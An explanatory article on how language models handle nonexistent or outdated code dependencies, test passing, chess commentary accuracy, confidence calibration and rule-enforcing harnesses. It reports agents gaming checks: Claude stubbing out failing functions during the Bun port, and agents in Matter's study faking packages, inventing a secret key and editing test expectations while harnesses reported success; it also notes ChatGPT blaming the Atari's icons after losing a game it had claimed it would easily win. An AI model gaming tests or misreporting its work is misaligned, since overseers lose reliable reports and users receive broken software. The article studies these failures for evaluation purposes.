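The rates are far higher when the user's request already contains the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that referred to things that don't exist. The models responded as if a nonexistent npm package existed on 94 percent of prompts, a PyPI module on 63 percent and a Java function on 33 percent. For the five largest models, the rates were 87, 50 and 15 percent. The npm figure comes from only twelve prompts, but the pattern resembles the results in *BrokenMath*, where models often accepted false theorems and built convincing answers on them.

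A *coding agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands, so it can look up a package before recommending it. TrendAI, for example, describes Claude Code searching the web to check that a package is available. Churilov's figures don't cover agents, and the best recent evidence on how agents use registries is about outdated versions rather than invented package names.

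In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a common package without naming it. They counted a run as outdated if the agent's choice of version excluded the latest release. This happened in 29 percent of runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The averages combine very different results. For npm and PyPI packages, neither agent chose an outdated version, because both used commands that fetch the newest release automatically, or left the version open. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects, has no such command, and both agents wrote an old version from memory in all 30 runs, such as version 4 of a component that had reached 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10 percent for Claude and 22 percent for DeepSeek. In Maven, a system for Java, Claude checked the registry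 in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, and DeepSeek chose outdated versions about three times as often as Claude.

Choosing an outdated version of a package is a less serious error than inventing a package. The outdated version usually works, though it may contain security holes that the latest release has fixed. In a few runs, the agents deliberately chose an older version for compatibility with other software on the machine.

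Sharma and colleagues then added a program that looked up every version and sent outdated ones back to the agent. This corrected 93 percent of Claude's outdated runs and 96 percent of DeepSeek's. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek's reasoning treated the correction as a possible *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction hidden in text that the model reads. In one of these runs, its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist", because the release was newer than its training data. Claude's harness labelled the message as coming from a trusted source, while DeepSeek's presented it as an error of unknown origin, which probably explains much of the difference in how the two models responded.

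### Functions that no longer exist, or never did

A real package in the right version can still lack the function that the code calls. Libraries rename and remove functions, but the models' training text includes years of code written for older versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an experiment on eight Python libraries in which 25 to 38 percent of the models' calls were to *deprecated* functions, which still work but which their developers advise against using and may remove. Tests normally don't catch a deprecated call until the function is removed.

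Naming the version in the request solves only part of the problem. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes a benchmark of 116 tasks that name a version, of which GPT-4o solved 39.9 percent within ten attempts. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that leading models solved 48 to 51 percent on a later version of that kind of test. Those models are no longer current. The same paper warns that a model with the right documentation in its prompt may still not follow it when the documentation conflicts with what the model learned in training.

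Asking a second model to spot bad calls is less reliable than looking them up. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) tested this on code that two models had adapted to a changed library. The judging model missed eight invented calls in each model's code, and half of the calls it flagged in one model's code were valid. The paper's own checker, which doesn't rely on a model's judgement, raised no false alarms but missed some errors, such as an invented function that had the same name as a real one but took different inputs.

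### Porting Bun with a compiler and a large test suite

An agent that can run the compiler and the tests doesn't need to get everything right at the first attempt. A striking example is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a developer's account of its own product, though the code and the tests are real and in use.

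The work was a generate-and-check loop. Claude first translated all 1,448 files, but none of the translations worked. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them in parallel. One copy fixed the errors in a part of the program, two others looked for reasons the fix was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections.

The reviewing copies were necessary because code can compile and still be badly wrong. In one case, the compiler accepted new code that passed a block of memory to another library for later use, then immediately freed it. The library would have used the memory after it was freed, then freed it a second time.

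Claude was told to get every part of the program to compile, and early on it began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The program would have compiled but not worked. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

Once the program ran, the work shifted to fixing failures in the test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms and after confirming that none had been skipped.

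Even so, users and developers have since found 19 regressions, or things that worked before the translation and not after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified example:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always adds the file. Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the release version, so the program no longer added the file, and automatic reloading broke in some projects. The Rust line compiles, and it works in the debug version.

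Sumner has fixed all 19, and the new version also removes 128 bugs from the old one. This suggests that models can produce very large programs that work well when strong rule checkers are available, but most projects have weaker ones. Bun already had an unusually thorough test suite, and because it was written in a third language, it could run on the translation unchanged. The original program also defined what the new one should do, and a request for something new rarely comes with such a definition.

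### Code that passes its tests and still falls short

Passing the tests is weaker evidence where no original exists. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, which counts as solving the problem if it passes the tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them.

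Maintainers disagree about quality, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these. After adjusting for that, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, so they don't mean that half of the changes were wrong. The more serious rejections were for changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem at all. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after the first review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

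Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they were written for one particular solution. METR checked a small sample and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change for only one of 27 problems.

Other failures lie outside what the tests measure. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) manually sorted errors in AI-written code and found that conflicts with the user's requirements were particularly common. A test can expose such a conflict only if whoever wrote it thought of the requirement.

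An agent can also pass tests in a way that defeats their purpose. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. An agent using the model Qwen3.5 Plus in the SetupX harness did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt.

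Programmers often write stand-ins for missing parts during testing, so writing one is not necessarily wrong. It was a problem here because the harness then mostly reported a successful setup. In another case, the software needed a secret key that the agent didn't have. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected result in the test to match.

The rule worked much better when the agent had a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both in place, neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked anything in 16 runs in a simple harness that Matter built. In an existing harness, Repo2Run, the same combination worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

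## Checking explanations, stated confidence and real cases of chess teaching

Chess libraries, compilers and tests check a move or a program, but not what the model writes about it. Someone who asks for a chess lesson mostly wants the explanation, and researchers have begun to check explanations too.

### From the rules to a description in words

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 questions, arranged roughly in the order people learn chess. The first group tests the rules, with tasks such as listing every legal move or giving the position after a series of moves. The others cover patterns such as pins and forks, short puzzles, evaluations of a position, and descriptions in words. Only exact answers count, so a list of legal moves that omits one is wrong.

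GPT-5 with reasoning did best, scoring 79.3 percent overall. It got 97 percent of the rules questions right but only 40 percent of the evaluations, where guessing among the five options would score 20 percent. Without reasoning, its overall score was 44.0 percent. Reasoning also raised DeepSeek V3.1 from 39.6 to 56.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 41.7 to 51.8 percent. Llama 4 Maverick scored 17 percent.

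GPT-5's rules score is impressive, at about 33 errors in 1,100 questions across 11 tasks. Even if every error had been in the task of listing all legal moves, GPT-5 would still have given a perfect list for about two-thirds of the positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 15 percent of positions when Świechowski and colleagues gave it chess as a set of logical rules. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but familiar notation probably helped GPT-5.

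ChessQA is weaker evidence on whether models that are better at describing chess are also better with its rules. In the description questions, the model sees a position and the move just played, and picks which of four human comments fits, without having to write anything. It can also reject some comments because they mention a piece that isn't there, so a good score may come from reading the board well.

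Fluent writing is a poor guide to understanding. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate explanations by five models, including its own. All five scored between 4.45 and 4.99 out of 5 for fluency but between 2.16 and 3.61 for using chess concepts correctly.

Some of GPT-5's wrong answers in ChessQA involved pieces that weren't on the board, and models did better when the prompt listed where every piece stood. In other cases, GPT-5's analysis was sound, but it answered with a different, worse move.

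### Checking commentary claim by claim

Checking chess commentary by hand is slow. For *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), experienced players each rated 250 comments on 50 moves, taking about 40 minutes per 50 comments. They agreed moderately on correctness, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, automated most of the checking. They gave six models a move and a position, written as a FEN string, and asked for an explanation suitable for a club player. The 325 pairs came from a classic textbook, annotated tournament games, and positions where people are likely to go wrong. GPT-5.4 then split each explanation into claims and the claims into details, and checked the details with chess tools. These tools can look up the piece on a square, list what it attacks, play out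 a line or consult the Stockfish engine.

One commentary, for example, claimed that the move Qe4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The move did centralise the queen, but the queen didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. A claim counts as incorrect if any detail in it is false.

Hebbar and colleagues also let four of the models use the chess tools while writing. The table gives percentages, and its last column leaves out positions where a model used up its tool calls and wrote nothing. Gemini did this on 29.8 percent of positions and DeepSeek on 4.0 percent.

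| Model | False details, no tools | False details, with tools | Fully correct claims, no tools | Fully correct claims, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 | 14.6 | 40.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | – | 22.0 | – |

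Hebbar and colleagues conclude that tools substantially reduce factual errors. This is true of individual details, but the share of fully correct claims hardly changed for three of the four models. Perhaps these models put more details into each claim when they had tools, or their remaining errors were spread over more claims. Even with tools, about two in five claims in GPT-5.4's commentary contained an error.

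The open models often put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal continuations. GPT-5.4 and Claude mostly avoided these errors, but without tools they wrote plausible lines that no longer fitted the board after several moves. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that further training a model to write commentary greatly reduced its misreadings of the board, but the model still had trouble keeping track of long lines.

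Models without tools were also bad at noticing that a move was a mistake. Excluding borderline cases, the set had 265 moves, of which 41 were mistakes or blunders. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only 5 of those were mistakes or blunders. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about 6. Claude criticised 40 moves, of which 9 were mistakes or blunders. With tools, GPT-5.4 identified all 41 and wrongly criticised only two good moves, but the tools included an engine's verdict on the move, so this mainly shows that the model could repeat that verdict.

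The test put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage because each could write at most 2,048 tokens, which left little room to work through a position before commenting on it. When the researchers tried the two Qwen models with reasoning switched on, the smaller one reached this limit on 46 of 50 positions before writing any commentary.

### True statements that miss the point

Hebbar and colleagues had lists of the points that expert annotators had made about 125 of the positions. No model, with or without tools, covered more than 58.3 percent of those points. The measure is strict, since a commentary gets no credit for equally good points that the experts didn't make, but some omissions were serious.

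In one position, Black gives check with Qh4+, and White's only good reply is to move the king to g1. Black's rook then captures on g2 with check, which opens the diagonal from Black's queen to White's undefended queen on e7. White has to deal with the check and loses the queen. One model's commentary praised Qh4+ and described threats to the king, all of them defensible, but never mentioned the rook move, so a student who read it would not learn why Qh4+ was strong.

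### How reliable the automatic checker is

Four players with online ratings between 1800 and 2200 rechecked 50 of the claims. They agreed with 83 to 94 percent of GPT-5.4's "incorrect" verdicts but only 14 to 57 percent of its "correct" ones, depending on the player. This suggests that GPT-5.4 misses many errors, but it had marked only 15 of these claims correct, and the researchers counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect.

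GPT-5.4 also rejected some valid claims, such as one commentary's claim that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The tools showed that the knight could still go there after several White replies. This supports the claim, but GPT-5.4 treated it as a contradiction.

The researchers repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.4, using commentary that models had written with tools. The ranking of the three models stayed the same, but each checker found fewer errors in its own commentary than the other checker did. GPT-5.4 marked 9.5 percent of the details in its own commentary as false, while Gemini marked 12.8 percent. In Gemini's commentary, Gemini marked 3.2 percent as false and GPT-5.4 marked 7.5 percent. Gemini may be better at chess, but some bias by the checkers towards their own commentary is hard to rule out. The error rates are estimates that could be off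 by several points.

A model that judges commentary without checking it against the board does far worse. Hebbar and colleagues also scored the commentaries with the automatic judge from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, which is given engine analysis and a reference comment but doesn't verify each claim. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9 percent of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half the details were false. These marks may be accurate as measures of relevance, but they don't help identify false commentary.

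### Stated confidence on chess and mathematics

The wording of an explanation is a vague measure of confidence, so researchers often ask the model for a percentage instead. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, did this with models that accept both text and images. They sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each band. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap:

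$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the band's accuracy and average stated confidence. A model that always states 95 percent confidence and is right 40 percent of the time has an error of 0.55.

The next table gives this error for questions presented as text. Each chess question has one right answer, and the scores do not separate illegal moves from other wrong answers.

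| Model | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| o4-mini | 0.025 | 0.309 |
| o1 | 0.007 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.007 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.008 | 0.534 |

The tiny calibration errors in mathematics are less impressive than they look, because those questions were easy. A model that always states high confidence and is nearly always right will be well calibrated, even if its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong. On MathVision, a harder set of problems with diagrams, GPT-4.1 was right 43.0 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.535. If it was overconfident in every confidence band, its stated confidence averaged about 96 percent.

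On the same problems, o1 and o3 had similar accuracy (51.0 and 56.0 percent), but o1's calibration error was 0.447 and o3's was 0.111, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the error. Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's lower error to its training to reason with images, but they can't test this because OpenAI hasn't published how it works.

A badly calibrated model could still be useful if it sounded less sure when it was wrong. For example, a model that is usually wrong is badly calibrated if it states 99 percent confidence in its right answers and 90 percent in its wrong ones, but a user could learn to distrust the answers given at 90 percent. The published figures suggest that Qwen2.5-VL 72B's stated confidence differed too little for this. It answered 24.1 percent of the chess questions correctly when they came as images, with a calibration error of 0.724. If we again assume that it was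 overconfident in every band, its average stated confidence was 96.5 percent. Even if it stated 100 percent for every right answer, its confidence in wrong answers must have averaged about 95 percent.

Asking this model for its confidence in a separate question, after it had answered, lowered its error to 0.612, which is still very large. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Evidence from proofs is mixed on whether models sound less sure when their answers are invalid. Models rarely admitted failure in the 2025 olympiad test but did so more often in First Proof's second batch. However, a claim of success is a much cruder measure of confidence than a percentage.

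No published study seems to compare language models' stated confidence with the legality of their chess moves. A researcher could easily ask a model for a move and the probability that it is legal, then check the move with a chess library.

### Confidence during a game

The closest experiment in actual play concerns a hidden fact instead of a rule. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant where a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The Regent starts as the king, but each player can secretly transfer the role to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and estimated how likely each enemy piece was to be the Regent.

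Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right in 1 of the 62 cases in which it captured a piece to which it had given a probability of at least 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8 such cases and GPT-5-mini in 2 of 14, which are too few to rank the models. The task may have been close to impossible, since no method Joshi tried reliably beat giving every piece the same probability once the rules no longer determined the answer. The wrong guesses are therefore excusable, but a well-calibrated player would have stated low probabilities.

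Flash-Lite's rate of illegal attempts rose from 1.2 percent in its first 25 moves to 4.5 percent in the next 25 and 20.0 percent after that, although few games lasted that long. The experiment doesn't show whether Flash-Lite was less confident in its later moves, because it stated probabilities only about the Regent.

Joshi also reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning switched off, made no illegal attempts but gave a usable set of probabilities only 3.8 percent of the time. He concludes that it was not tracking the board. That is possible, but answers in the wrong format would also have counted as unusable.

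### Messi's chess lesson

In October 2026, an advertisement for ChatGPT showed the footballer Lionel Messi asking for a chess lesson. According to Kommersant's *Лионель Мессии сыграл в шахматы с помощью ChatGPT* (2026), he tells the chatbot in Spanish that it knows his style, asks for a good opening, step by step, and makes two pawn moves before the clip ends. The post had 1.7 million likes by midday on October 22. OpenAI had already worked with Messi that summer on a campaign about AI and football fans, which Marketing-Interactive's *Did OpenAI just make Messi the GOAT of prompting?* covered.

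ChatGPT's answer is an opening called "GOAT Horns", a play on "greatest of all time". Singh (2026), in *Messi Asks ChatGPT for an Opening. The Internet Finds a Blunder*, points out that the kings and queens are swapped on the digital board in the Instagram version. The queens should be on the d-file and the kings on the e-file.

There seems to be no public account of whether the model or the production team made the board, and no public reply from OpenAI. A designer could have made the mistake as easily as a model, because flipping a picture of the correct starting position from left to right swaps exactly these pieces. The advertisement shows that a basic error in a chess lesson can get past everyone who approves it, but it isn't evidence of how well ChatGPT teaches.

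It also shows that checking moves alone can miss a faulty board. Advancing a pawn from its starting square is legal on both the correct board and the faulty one, so a program that checked only Messi's two moves would have found nothing wrong.

### Reports from individual users

According to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT confidently loses chess match to 1979 Atari game* (2025), ChatGPT told the software engineer Robert Caruso that it could easily beat *Video Chess*, a four-kilobyte program. During the 90-minute session, it confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. It blamed the Atari's icons, but switching to standard notation didn't solve the problem. This is one person's account of one session, so it can't show how often such predictions are wrong. A chatbot's prediction about a whole game is also different from its confidence in a particular move.

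In August 2026, a user complained about an AI chess coach in a post titled *LLM Chess Logic Hallucination* on Google's forum for AI developers. The coach had an engine's recommended line, in which Black's queen captures a rook on f1 with check. The coach described this capture as "forcing an exchange of queens", although White's queen was on c3 and the queens were exchanged only later in the line. The user didn't say which model the coach used and left out one of White's moves, so nobody can replay the whole line. The case is only an illustration of how a model can receive correct analysis and still describe it wrongly.

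The post also includes a chatbot's corrected explanation, which identifies the captured rook but makes a new mistake. It gives "to defend g2" as the reason White's knight goes to f3. A knight on f3 doesn't guard g2, but the move prevents checkmate there by capturing the pawn that supported Black's queen.

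## Experiments with tools that enforce the rules

Developers can build a chess coach on a language model that sometimes proposes illegal moves, because a chess library can give the model the legal moves in advance, reject illegal ones afterwards, or block them while the model is writing. Researchers have tried all three methods, and have also trained models against a checker and connected one to a chess engine's network. Most of these fixes greatly reduce rule-breaking, but their effect on the quality of the advice is smaller and harder to predict.

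### A list of legal moves in the prompt

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play each other and two chess programs in over 800 games. The prompt listed the legal moves in only some of the games. The models normally received the position as a FEN string and the last ten moves, and they forfeited the game after several failed attempts at a move. The table gives illegal moves and format errors as percentages of all attempts, including retries.

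| Model | Illegal, no list | Illegal, with list | Format errors, no list | Format errors, with list | Rating, no list | Rating, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 8.7 | 0.3 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 1743 | 1830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 31.8 | 1616 | 1819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1623 | 1686 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 30.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1472 | 1776 |
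| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1482 | 1553 |

The list almost eliminated illegal moves. It reduced Gemini's format errors much less, and nearly a third of that model's answers were still unreadable.

The ratings improved less. Only Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model that the researchers had trained on chess, gained clearly more than the margin of error. On the same scale, a program that picks legal moves at random is rated 1524. Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, is rated 2220 and won all 44 of its games. The best language model, o3, reached 1948 without the list.

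Much of the change was in how the games ended. GPT-4.1 forfeited 34 of its 106 games without the list and 12 of 182 with it, while its draws rose from 1 to 84. Many of the drawn games continued until neither side had enough pieces left to give checkmate. The random player benefited most from forfeits. Of its 91 wins, 87 came because its opponent failed to produce a legal move.

Games compare the two conditions only roughly, because the opponents and positions differ. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the same 1,000 positions with and without the list and counted how often the chosen move was among the engine's top three. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share rose from 16.9 to 26.7 percent, mainly because many of its moves without the list had been illegal. The strongest models gained little or nothing. o3 fell from 62.0 to 58.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 40.5 to 37.6 and GPT-4.1 from 29.3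 to 25.9. Each of these drops could be due to chance, but together they make it unlikely that the list helped these models find good moves.

### Generate and check

A list of permitted outputs is practical in chess, where a position has about 30 legal moves, but nobody can list every valid proof or program. The alternative is to let the model propose something and then test it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a general version of this for planning tasks. A simplified form of their loop looks like this:

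```
feedback = nothing
repeat up to K times:
    answer = model(task, feedback)
    errors = everything the checkers find wrong with answer
    if there are no errors: return answer
    feedback = answer and errors
return "no answer passed"
```

If the checkers are correct, every answer the loop returns obeys the rules they test, however bad the model is. A worse model only makes the loop return "no answer passed" more often. But the loop can't find a valid answer if the model never proposes one.

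Kambhampati and colleagues insist that the checkers be separate programs, because they had found GPT-4 no better at checking solutions than at producing them. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Letting it criticise its own colourings made the results worse, since it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Their general claim that language models can't check their own work now looks wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, did far better on olympiad proofs when it repeatedly checked and revised them. But self-checking still can't guarantee that an answer follows the rules, as a correct rule checker can.

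### Feedback against ten independent tries

A feedback loop also gives the model more attempts, so a fair test must compare it with the same number of attempts without feedback. Tang made this comparison in May 2026 with four models of about 3 billion parameters on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. Two were general models, and the other two were ChessGPT models, which are versions of RedPajama trained further on chess text. In the ten-try condition, a position counts as legal if any of the ten answers was legal, and as right if any was right. The table gives percentages, with unreadable answers counted as illegal.

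| Model | Legal: one try | Legal: ten tries | Legal: feedback | Right: one try | Right: ten tries | Right: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA | 5.5 | 51.5 | 81.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| RedPajama | 19.3 | 50.8 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 27.9 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 21.3 | 38.0 | 29.6 |

Feedback helped the two general models a lot. Without it, RedPajama produced a legal move within ten tries in only 50.8 percent of positions. If the tries had been independent, each with a 19.3 percent chance of success, it would have done so in about 88 percent ($1 - 0.807^{10}$). It evidently kept failing on the same positions, which is where feedback should be most useful.

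However, the feedback after an illegal move listed every legal move in the position, so the list alone may explain the higher rates of legal moves. A second checker, the Stockfish engine, rejected any legal move that didn't bring checkmate closer, and the message then listed the other legal moves.

This makes the share of right moves less impressive. Suppose a position has 40 legal moves and one of them is right. A program that tries ten different legal moves at random will find the right one 25 percent of the time, because the engine stops it once it plays that move. RedPajama's 21.2 percent is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything about the positions from the feedback.

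For ChessGPT-Base, feedback worked much worse than ten fresh tries. Tang suggests that training had already built part of the checker's information into this model. That would explain why feedback added little, but not why it did harm. Perhaps the growing record of rejected moves was unlike anything in the model's training data, or kept the model close to its first idea when a fresh start would have produced more variety. By contrast, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the reasoning model o1 seemed to benefit more from a checker's feedback than earlier models had. The researchers couldn't see o1's reasoning, so they couldn't tell how it used the feedback.

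Using Stockfish to check a language model's moves is an odd way to choose a chess move, because Stockfish can already find the best one itself. Having a model generate answers and a tool check them is more useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with Lean proofs or code that has to compile and pass its tests.

### Constrained decoding

A loop waits for a complete answer before testing it. *Constrained decoding* acts earlier, each time the model is about to choose a token. A program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of every other token to zero, an operation known as masking. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

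$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ in } A$$

Here $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p$ is the model's original probability.

The earlier example of an illegal Qh5, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5, shows how this can affect advice. The queen's only legal move there is to e2. Suppose a model gives Qh5 a probability of 60 percent, the pawn move d3 20 percent, castling 15 percent and Qe2 5 percent, and that it writes a queen move as two tokens, "Q" and then the square.

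| Move | Model's own probability | After discarding illegal moves | After masking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qh5 (illegal) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| d3 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Castling | 15% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Qe2 | 5% | 12.5% | 65% |

If the harness discards illegal moves and queries the model again, d3 becomes the most likely answer. If a mask blocks illegal tokens instead, the usual answer is Qe2, the move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The mask can't block "Q", because Qe2 is legal, so the model still starts a queen move 65 percent of the time. The mask then blocks every square except e2.

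Qe2 is a playable move, so it does little harm here. But if the model then writes "threatening mate on f7", as it might have after Qh5, the explanation is false, and a mask that enforces only the rules of chess won't block it.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) analyses this distortion mathematically and finds that it grows as the model gives less probability to valid continuations. The paper proposes letting the model write a free draft first and applying the mask only when the model copies the result into the required format. On school mathematics problems with a strict output format, this raised the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2 to 39.0 percent.

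Researchers disagree about how much harm the mask itself does. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, masking the final answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones. *The Format Tax* (2026) finds that models lose accuracy when they have to answer in a fixed format, but that most of the loss comes from asking for the format in the prompt and little from the mask. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid format can leave models with under 3 billion parameters no room to work out a problem, so they give a wrong answer in a valid format.

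These findings are reasonably consistent. A mask does little damage when the model has already worked out its answer and only has to write it down, but more if it interrupts the model's reasoning.

### Masking type errors in code

Blocking syntax errors in code is fairly easy, but it prevents few compilation errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests of models' TypeScript code, only 6 percent of compilation errors were syntax errors and the rest were type errors.

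An ordinary compiler can't provide a mask for these, because it judges whole programs and would reject almost any unfinished one. The researchers therefore built a program that determines whether unfinished code can still become well-typed. One of their examples stops in the middle of a line:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
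```

The function `parseInt` needs text, but `num` is a number. The model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but doesn't compile. With type constraints, the checker blocks that continuation, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and finds `.toString()`. The model then continues with that.

On two standard sets of programming problems, the mask cut compilation errors by more than half when models wrote new code or translated it from another language. The guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes, which may be why some errors remained. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by a relative 3.5 to 5.5 percent, so if 60 percent of a model's programs worked before, about 62 or 63 percent would work afterwards. Most of the programs that the mask saved from a type error must therefore have failed for some other reason. The gain was larger,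 37 percent on average, when models repaired code that didn't compile, where the type error was often the main problem.

### Checkers that a model writes itself

All of these methods need a rule checker written for each new game or format. Lou and colleagues had a language model write the checker. They started from the observation that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost most of its games in Google's chess competition through illegal moves, even though it can write working programs.

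In *AutoHarness*, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one function that proposes a move and another that judges whether a move is legal. The system tests this code in ten copies of the game, running each for up to 1,000 steps or until the first illegal move. Gemini receives up to five of the failures and revises the code. The system keeps many drafts and chooses which to revise next partly at random, favoring those with few errors. Training ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

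The finished code tests each move Gemini proposes, and if the move is illegal, Gemini gets a warning and a request for another. The researchers tried this on 145 text games, removing any list of available moves from the game's messages. Chess was among the hardest, needing 64 rounds of revision, while more than half of the 32 games they examined most closely needed fewer than ten. In new tests, the code made no illegal moves in any of the 145 games.

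Playing strength was tested on 32 games, 16 of them for two players. In the two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a rule-enforcing harness won 56.3 percent of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2 percent. This shows that a harness can help more than a larger model, but not that Flash chose better moves, because Pro had no harness and could lose through illegal moves. Giving both models the same harness would have separated the effect of preventing illegal moves from the effect of choosing better ones.

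The researchers also had Gemini write programs that play the 16 single-player games without calling a language model. These programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run. GPT-5.2 did better on five games and worse on three, but its average was lower because it trailed by larger margins on those three.

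AutoHarness still needs a correct rule checker. The game software reported illegal moves, and Gemini learned to reproduce those checks in code. This is useful when the original checker won't be available later, but it doesn't help in a field where no checker exists. The finding of no illegal moves also applies only to the test games, which may never have reached a rare situation that the code handles wrongly.

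### A game model that passed every check

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how serious a rare gap can be. A language model wrote a program containing the rules of a small relative of chess, and a conventional search program used it to choose moves. The game is played on a 5-by-5 board, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 half-moves, but left it out of the language model's instructions.

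The program had to match the real game at every step of about 40 randomly played games. The extra rule decides only about 2.5 percent of random games, because most end earlier or with equal pieces, but it decides about half of the games between competent players, who defend their generals.

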